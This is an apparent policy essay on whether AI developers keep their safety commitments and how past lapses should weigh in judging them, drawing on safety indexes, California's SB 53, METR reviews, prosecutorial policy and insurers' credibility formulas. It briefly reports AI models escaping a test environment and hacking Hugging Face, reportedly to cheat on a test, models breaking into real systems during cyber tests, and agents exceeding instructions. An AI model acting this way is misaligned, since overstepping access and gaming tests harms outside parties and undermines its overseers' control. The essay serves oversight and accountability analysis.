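A broader scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It collected public documents and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas.

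Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary shows that the best grade for sharing information was a B+, but the best for existential safety was a D+. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of far more capable AI.

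The index measures companies against the reviewers' own standards, so a company can keep every promise and still get a poor grade. The reviewers chose how to weight each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Not all the reviewers are detached observers, since one founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own framework.

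### Late and missing documents

The Seoul promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is one of the easier ones to check. xAI published only a draft that month and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline too, and then released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. It published both the report and the revised framework in August 2025.

Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, also made the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework.

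Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model's first safety document until about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental. When 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, it said it was honouring them. A three-week delay may do no harm if the company finished its tests before the release, but outsiders could not confirm that until the document appeared.

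### OpenAI and California's law

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this category required safeguards against a model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

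OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. Encode's general counsel replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

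As with Microsoft's 1995 settlement, the dispute is about how to read one clause, but here OpenAI wrote the clause itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. There might have been nothing to dispute if OpenAI had clarified the clause before the release.

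In a far more serious incident in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that no disclosure rule required it to. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called this gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

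In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An executive at another AI firm told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules might protect the public and also shield OpenAI from smaller competitors that could not afford to comply.

### Promises kept early and promises rewritten

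Developers have kept some commitments before they had to. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might act against its wishes, along with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for duties that might later apply under the company's framework. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

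The Future of Life Institute found that the same four companies have also weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Some now say their decision would depend on what competitors do. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse this change, which the company made in the third version of its framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), voluntary promises were weakening before governments had a durable replacement.

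Companies defend the change by arguing, reasonably, that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But that was equally true when they made the promises, which were valuable mainly because they would apply even when stopping was against a company's interests.

Compliance with a promise to pause is also unusually hard to measure. The promise requires nothing until a model becomes dangerous enough, and a company can rewrite or drop it before then without breaking it. A count of breaches would therefore be the same for a company that dropped its promise as for one that kept it.

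Smaller revisions are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that could help create new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold may be stricter, looser or easier to measure. Somebody also has to decide when a model has crossed it. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models it had in mid-July. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

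### Letting assessors inside

Disagreements like that one are possible only because outsiders have begun to see evidence that companies don't publish. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed another part of the August report, on the risk that Anthropic's models would behave dangerously in high-stakes settings. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

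Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review or removed any part of the text, but it did neither. METR showed the company a draft and changed none of its conclusions afterward. The researchers did not collect their own evidence, so the review is still mostly a check of whether Anthropic's argument is coherent. They expected METR's later work with the company to follow different terms.

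Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a much closer arrangement, in which a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the team has six members, who have company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports and can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

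The first results were mixed. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The study lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know that some is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

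SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before the terms came out, that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges's point about authority is the stronger one, because prosecutors can punish a company that obstructs a court-ordered monitor, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave.

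Government bodies could fill part of that gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that leaves developers to design their own safeguards but gives public agencies the power to check them. The paper concludes that California still needs to strengthen the evaluators it would rely on and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Closer scrutiny has already added incidents to one company's record. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts, which found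 no other cases as serious.

### Have early lapses led to later ones?

At xAI, early lapses predicted later ones to some extent. The company missed the deadline agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit for publishing a safety framework, then missed a deadline it had set itself. Two months after that, it released Grok 4 without a safety report. It later fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's AI safety index. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 but rose from sixth to fourth in the index after publishing a more detailed safety framework.

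OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Five months after the dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its models attacked Hugging Face. The dispute looks like a relevant warning because both events concern the control of models that are good at hacking, although the dispute was about a released product and the attack came from different models during internal testing. Nobody has established that OpenAI broke its framework in February, and the attack doesn't show whether it did.

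Sizov reports that incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions came to light every week or two from late August. Most of the reports he links to concern OpenAI. Not all of these incidents were broken promises. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president presented the problem as industry-wide.

Anthropic's four break-ins are also weaker evidence of repeated carelessness than four unrelated incidents would be. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, so they are closer to a single fault that led to four break-ins than to a fault that Anthropic failed to correct.

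The two companies with the best scores have also reported some of the most alarming incidents. They run many agents and tests, so incidents have more chances to occur, and they have searched for problems and published what they found. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

Good disclosure does seem to persist. Four companies appear in both the White House study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, and the 2026 index. They ranked in the same order in both, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swapped first and second place. With only four companies, however, chance alone would produce an order at least that similar one time in six.

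Luck could also produce a few repeat offenders. If each of nine developers had a 30% chance of missing an important commitment in any year, whatever its history, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of them missed a commitment two years in a row.

The record is too short to rule out that one lapse by an AI developer makes another more likely. The oldest government commitments are less than three and a half years old, California's law has been in force for 11 months, and New York's has not yet taken effect. By comparison, the Federal Trade Commission penalised Facebook almost seven years after the company's first privacy order. To test this, researchers would need a dated list of every commitment each developer has made, including the ones it kept and the ones it rewrote before they applied.

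## How much should a past record count in judging an AI developer?

Governments and customers can't wait for a longer record before deciding how far to trust each AI developer. American prosecutors and insurers often make similar judgements from short or patchy records, prosecutors using written rules and insurers using a formula.

### How prosecutors weigh old cases

Lisa Monaco told prosecutors to consider a company's whole history. Her later memo, the Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022), gives the most weight to recent American criminal cases and to misconduct under the same managers or by the same staff. Under the memo, prosecutors should generally give less weight to a criminal case resolved more than ten years before the conduct now under investigation, and to a civil or regulatory case resolved more than five years before it.

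Anyone judging a company's record should also ask whether the old and new misconduct had the same root cause. A bribery case and an accounting case, for example, could both come from sales targets that staff can't meet honestly. If a company bought a business that had already offended, the offence counts for less once the buyer has fixed the cause and brought the business into a sound compliance programme.

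Monaco discounted old cases because they may be less informative about how a company behaves today. She cited no study to support the ten-year and five-year limits, and the evidence on how quickly a record loses its predictive value is mixed. American factories were about as likely to repeat a safety violation after eight years as after four, whereas financial advisers became much less likely to reoffend over a similar period. Monaco allowed prosecutors to give older cases more weight if a company's misconduct kept recurring.

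In July 2026, after the change of administration, both discounts were still in the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, which guide prosecutors across the department. The principles list ten things to consider, including whether the new conduct came before, during or after the old, the point on which Connor and Werden disagreed. Prosecutors also consider whether the company was on probation or had a monitor at the time.

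A policy announced in March 2026 is stricter on repeat offenders. According to the Department of Justice, it covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. A company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates and puts things right can normally expect prosecutors not to charge it, but it can lose that assurance because of a past criminal case. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the Criminal Division used to count a past case only if it was both similar to the new one and less than five years old, whereas now either is enough. A company that settled a bribery case in 2010 and reports new bribery in 2026 therefore loses the assurance, even though the older principles would give the 2010 case less weight because of its age.

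A company that loses it is moderately worse off, since it can still get a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the usual range. In October 2026 the department told prosecutors in its new Fraud Division to follow its general policies on companies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

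Unlike forecasters, prosecutors have a reason to count a company's record even if it barely raises the chance that the company will offend again. They may think the company deserves a heavier punishment because it ignored a warning.

### What a record adds to a fine

The federal sentencing guidelines add points for a company's past misconduct. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Score* (2013), every company starts with 5 points. It gets 1 more if it offended within ten years of a conviction for similar misconduct, or of civil or administrative findings on at least two separate instances of it. It gets 2 more instead of 1 if it offended within five years.

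The total score determines how far the judge multiplies a base fine. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a score of 5 means a fine of 1 to 2 times the base, and a score of 7 means 1.4 to 2.8 times. If nothing else changes the score, a recent conviction for similar misconduct raises it from 5 to 7. With a base fine of $10 million, the range would rise from $10–20 million to $14–28 million. Unrelated past misconduct adds no points, but the judge may consider it when choosing a fine within the range, along with the criminal record of any senior manager who took part in the offence.

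Few sentenced companies have a past record that counts towards their culpability score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers 36 organisations whose fines judges set under the federal sentencing guidelines in fiscal 2025, and only two had such a record. That is about 6%, well below Monaco's estimate that 10% to 20% of major cases involve repeat offenders. But her estimate covered large cases and included deferred prosecution agreements, which don't count towards the score.

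### How insurers blend a record with an average

Insurers need a forecast, not a punishment. If a company has made three claims in five years, an insurer has to work out how much of that was bad luck before setting next year's price. Actuaries do this by blending the company's own record with the average for similar companies:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate, where Z = n / (n + K)

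Here n is the number of years observed, and Z is the weight on the company's own record, between 0 and 1. Actuaries calculate K by dividing the random variation in a single company's yearly results by the variation between companies' true rates. A larger K means that a year of data is less informative. K is large when luck causes most of the variation in a company's results, or when companies' true rates are similar.

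Suppose an AI developer has broken three safety commitments in five years, a rate of 0.6 a year. The average for its class is 0.1 a year, and K is 10. Z is then 5 / (5 + 10), or one third, and the estimate is one third of 0.6 plus two thirds of 0.1, or about 0.27 breaches a year. This is nearly three times the class average but less than half the developer's own past rate. The table shows how the estimate changes with the record and K when the class rate is 0.1.

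| Invented developer | Years observed | Breaches | K | Weight on own record | Estimated breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 | 3 | 10 | 33% | 0.27 |
| Same rate for much longer | 20 | 12 | 10 | 67% | 0.43 |
| New, with one early breach | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% | 0.18 |
| No breaches so far | 5 | 0 | 10 | 33% | 0.07 |
| In a class of very similar companies | 5 | 3 | 40 | 11% | 0.16 |
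| In a class of very different companies | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 67% | 0.43 |

The blend allows for regression to the mean, but it assumes that each company's true rate stays the same, which is unrealistic for a laboratory that changes its products and staff every year. One remedy is to give older years less weight. If each year counts for 80% as much as the year after it, a century of records counts as only five full years. With K at 10, the weight on the company's own record then never exceeds a third. The Justice Department's ten-year and five-year limits are a cruder way to discount old records.

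### Trying the formula on xAI

An insurer can estimate K and the class rate from thousands of customers. There are only about nine leading AI developers, and most of their commitments are less than three years old, so anyone who applies the formula to them has to guess both K and the class rate.

xAI shows how much the guesses matter. Its three lapses over safety documents in the two and a half years since the Seoul summit are a rate of 1.2 a year. If the average developer has 0.3 a year and K is 10, xAI's own record gets a weight of 20% and the estimate is 0.48 a year. With K at 3, the estimate rises to 0.71.

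The estimate also depends on how one counts the lapses. All three came within about five months, so they may have had a single cause, such as a small or overworked safety team. Counting them as one lapse lowers the first estimate from 0.48 to 0.32, barely above the assumed average.

The choice of class is just as uncertain. One could compare xAI with other AI developers, with young technology companies or with all companies that have made promises to a government. When a company's own record gets a weight of only 20%, the class average gets the other 80%, so deciding which companies xAI resembles may matter more than assessing its character.

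### When an old lapse deserves more weight

A lapse is a better guide to the future if the people responsible for it are still in charge. The founders who made a young laboratory's first safety promises often still run it, which is a reason to take its early conduct seriously. That conduct is weaker evidence if the laboratory has since grown tenfold, because most of its staff are new. New leadership is also a reason to give an old lapse less weight, but not to ignore it, since the banks that suffered in 1998 tended to suffer again whether or not they had changed their chief executive.

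Incentives matter at least as much. Volkswagen had little reason to cheat on American diesel tests once it stopped selling diesel cars there. AI developers still gain by releasing a model before their competitors do, so a safety report that was late because of a rushed release is a fairly good sign that future reports will be late too. However, all the leading developers are under this pressure, which raises their average rate of misconduct and may make them more alike. That similarity would be a reason to put less weight on the differences between their records.

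A past record should also count for more when the old duty resembles the new one. A late safety report is useful evidence about whether the next report will be on time, but much weaker evidence about whether someone will steal the company's model weights. Different engineers handle security, and a company may be good at it but bad at paperwork.

Outside supervision makes a record harder to interpret. Companies in Gallo and colleagues' study had fewer violations while a monitor was present. A developer that behaves well with METR's staff in its offices might behave less well without them, so if the supervision ends, its good record from those years should count only in part. A breach under supervision is a worse sign than usual, and federal prosecutors apply the same principle to companies on probation.

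It also matters who found the problem. The law firm Covington warned in 2022 that the Justice Department's stance on repeat offenders could discourage companies from reporting themselves, because a report might lead to charges. AI developers could also disclose less if critics treated the incidents they disclosed the same as those uncovered by journalists or regulators. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own test transcripts are evidence about the safety of its tests, but poor evidence that it is more careless than a developer that never checked its transcripts.

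### A young laboratory and an old company

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have short histories, and nearly everything on their records concerns AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft have decades of cases, but most are about privacy, competition and other matters other than AI, so outsiders don't necessarily know much more about how these older companies handle AI.

One way to compare a large company's long record with a young AI laboratory's short one is to estimate how much a year of conduct in another field reveals about AI safety. If it reveals a tenth as much as a year of direct evidence, 20 years of antitrust and privacy cases provide as much evidence as two years of AI commitments, which is about what the public has learned directly about the young laboratories since 2024. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but a low figure fits the weak links researchers have found between different kinds of misconduct.

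The privacy orders that Google and Facebook allegedly broke within months are a fairly close parallel to an AI developer's safety framework, because complying with either requires someone to check each product against promises that other people in the company made earlier. A price-fixing conviction would be much weaker evidence of whether a company will do that checking.

Under the sentencing guidelines, a judge counts only a division's own history if the division has its own management, a high degree of autonomy and separate accounts. Prosecutors similarly give less weight to cases from distant parts of a corporate group that don't share managers or compliance staff. For an AI laboratory inside a large company, the parent's record is relevant if the parent's executives decide when a model is ready for release and its lawyers edit the safety report. If the laboratory makes those decisions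 itself, its own record should count for more.

Under the guidelines, a company also keeps its history when it reorganises as a new legal entity. If two companies merge but continue as separately managed divisions, each division keeps its own history. A forecaster can apply the same rule to an AI developer that changes its name or corporate structure but keeps the same people doing the same work.

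When a laboratory is too new to have much of a record, its leaders' conduct in earlier jobs may be the best evidence available. Kedia and colleagues found signs that some executives carried a higher risk of false accounts from one company to the next. But that study covered financial reporting, and the engineers who start a laboratory may never have held a job with comparable duties.

### Should the stakes increase the weight?

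People who want a bad record to count heavily usually point first to the possible harm. An advanced AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could kill far more people than a refinery explosion, and a developer's work is hard for outsiders to check before a release. They argue that a company that has misled people before should not get the benefit of the doubt.

The size of the harm is a good reason to act on a small risk, but it doesn't make the harm more likely. Suppose an outside inspection costs $5 million a year and halves the number of breaches, and each breach does $50 million of harm on average. For a developer with the class average of 0.1 breaches a year, the inspection prevents $2.5 million of harm a year and isn't worth its cost. For a developer whose bad record raises the estimate to 0.27, it prevents about $6.7 million and is worth it.

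If each breach did $1 billion of harm instead, the inspection would be worthwhile for every developer in the table, including the one with no breaches. Very severe harm is therefore mainly a reason to inspect every developer. A regulator with too few inspectors could still use records to decide which developers to inspect first.

Weak outside checks are a better reason to give some kinds of misconduct extra weight. Outsiders rely mainly on developers' own safety reports. If a developer has hidden evidence from the authorities, as Ericsson did, they have good reason to doubt its next report, even if its models have never hurt anyone. But weak checks also leave many lapses undetected, which makes a company's record a less reliable way to tell good companies from bad ones.

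One objection to giving records much weight is that the technology changes too fast for old conduct to be a useful guide. A safety test that was adequate for a model in 2024 may be useless for one that can work alone for a day, and the company that ran it may since have built a much better test, or none. Another objection is that there are too few developers to show which early lapses mattered. Both objections are sound, and the formula accounts for them by putting more weight on the class average. But that average is uncertain, so discounting a developer's bad record doesn't justify assuming that the developer is safe.

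The most serious objection to relying on a past record is that catastrophes may have different causes from ordinary violations. BP's injury rates didn't predict its explosions, and a count of late safety reports may not predict whether a developer loses control of a model. If so, even a perfect forecast of late reports wouldn't help predict the risk that matters most.

### Why a clean record reveals little about disasters

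A clean record is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. Suppose one AI developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 5% chance, and nobody knows which is which. The safer one has a 97% chance of a clean record after three years, and the more dangerous one has an 86% chance. If one of the two is picked at random, three clean years raise the chance that it is the safer one from 50% to only 53%. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 50 clean years.

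Combining the whole industry's experience doesn't help much. If nine developers each had a 5% yearly risk of a disaster, there would still be a 25% chance that none of them had one in three years.

The insurers' formula leads to the same conclusion. If the average risk of a disaster is 1% a year, and developers' true risks typically differ from that by about one percentage point, K is about 100. Three clean years then get a weight of 3% and lower the estimated risk from 1% to 0.97%. A single disaster in those three years would nearly double the estimate, to 1.9%. A disaster is therefore much more informative than its absence, but the information comes only after the harm has happened.

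Even these figures overstate how much a clean record shows, because they are based on the assumption that the danger stays constant. A laboratory's early models may have been unable to cause a disaster however carelessly it handled them. Its clean years with those models are weak evidence of how it will handle more capable ones.

The Trump administration has also kept cancelling enforcement actions, so a clean federal record reveals even less. Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* reports that the administration had cancelled actions against 205 corporations by October 2026.

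Smaller failures are more useful if they could lead to a disaster, as with the naphtha overflow at Toledo three years before the fatal fire. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is a model that gets out of a test environment without doing serious harm. Such escapes are more common than disasters, so outsiders can learn from them sooner. Outsiders can ask how long the developer took to notice, whether it fixed the underlying cause or only the particular fault, and whether another model later got out the same way.
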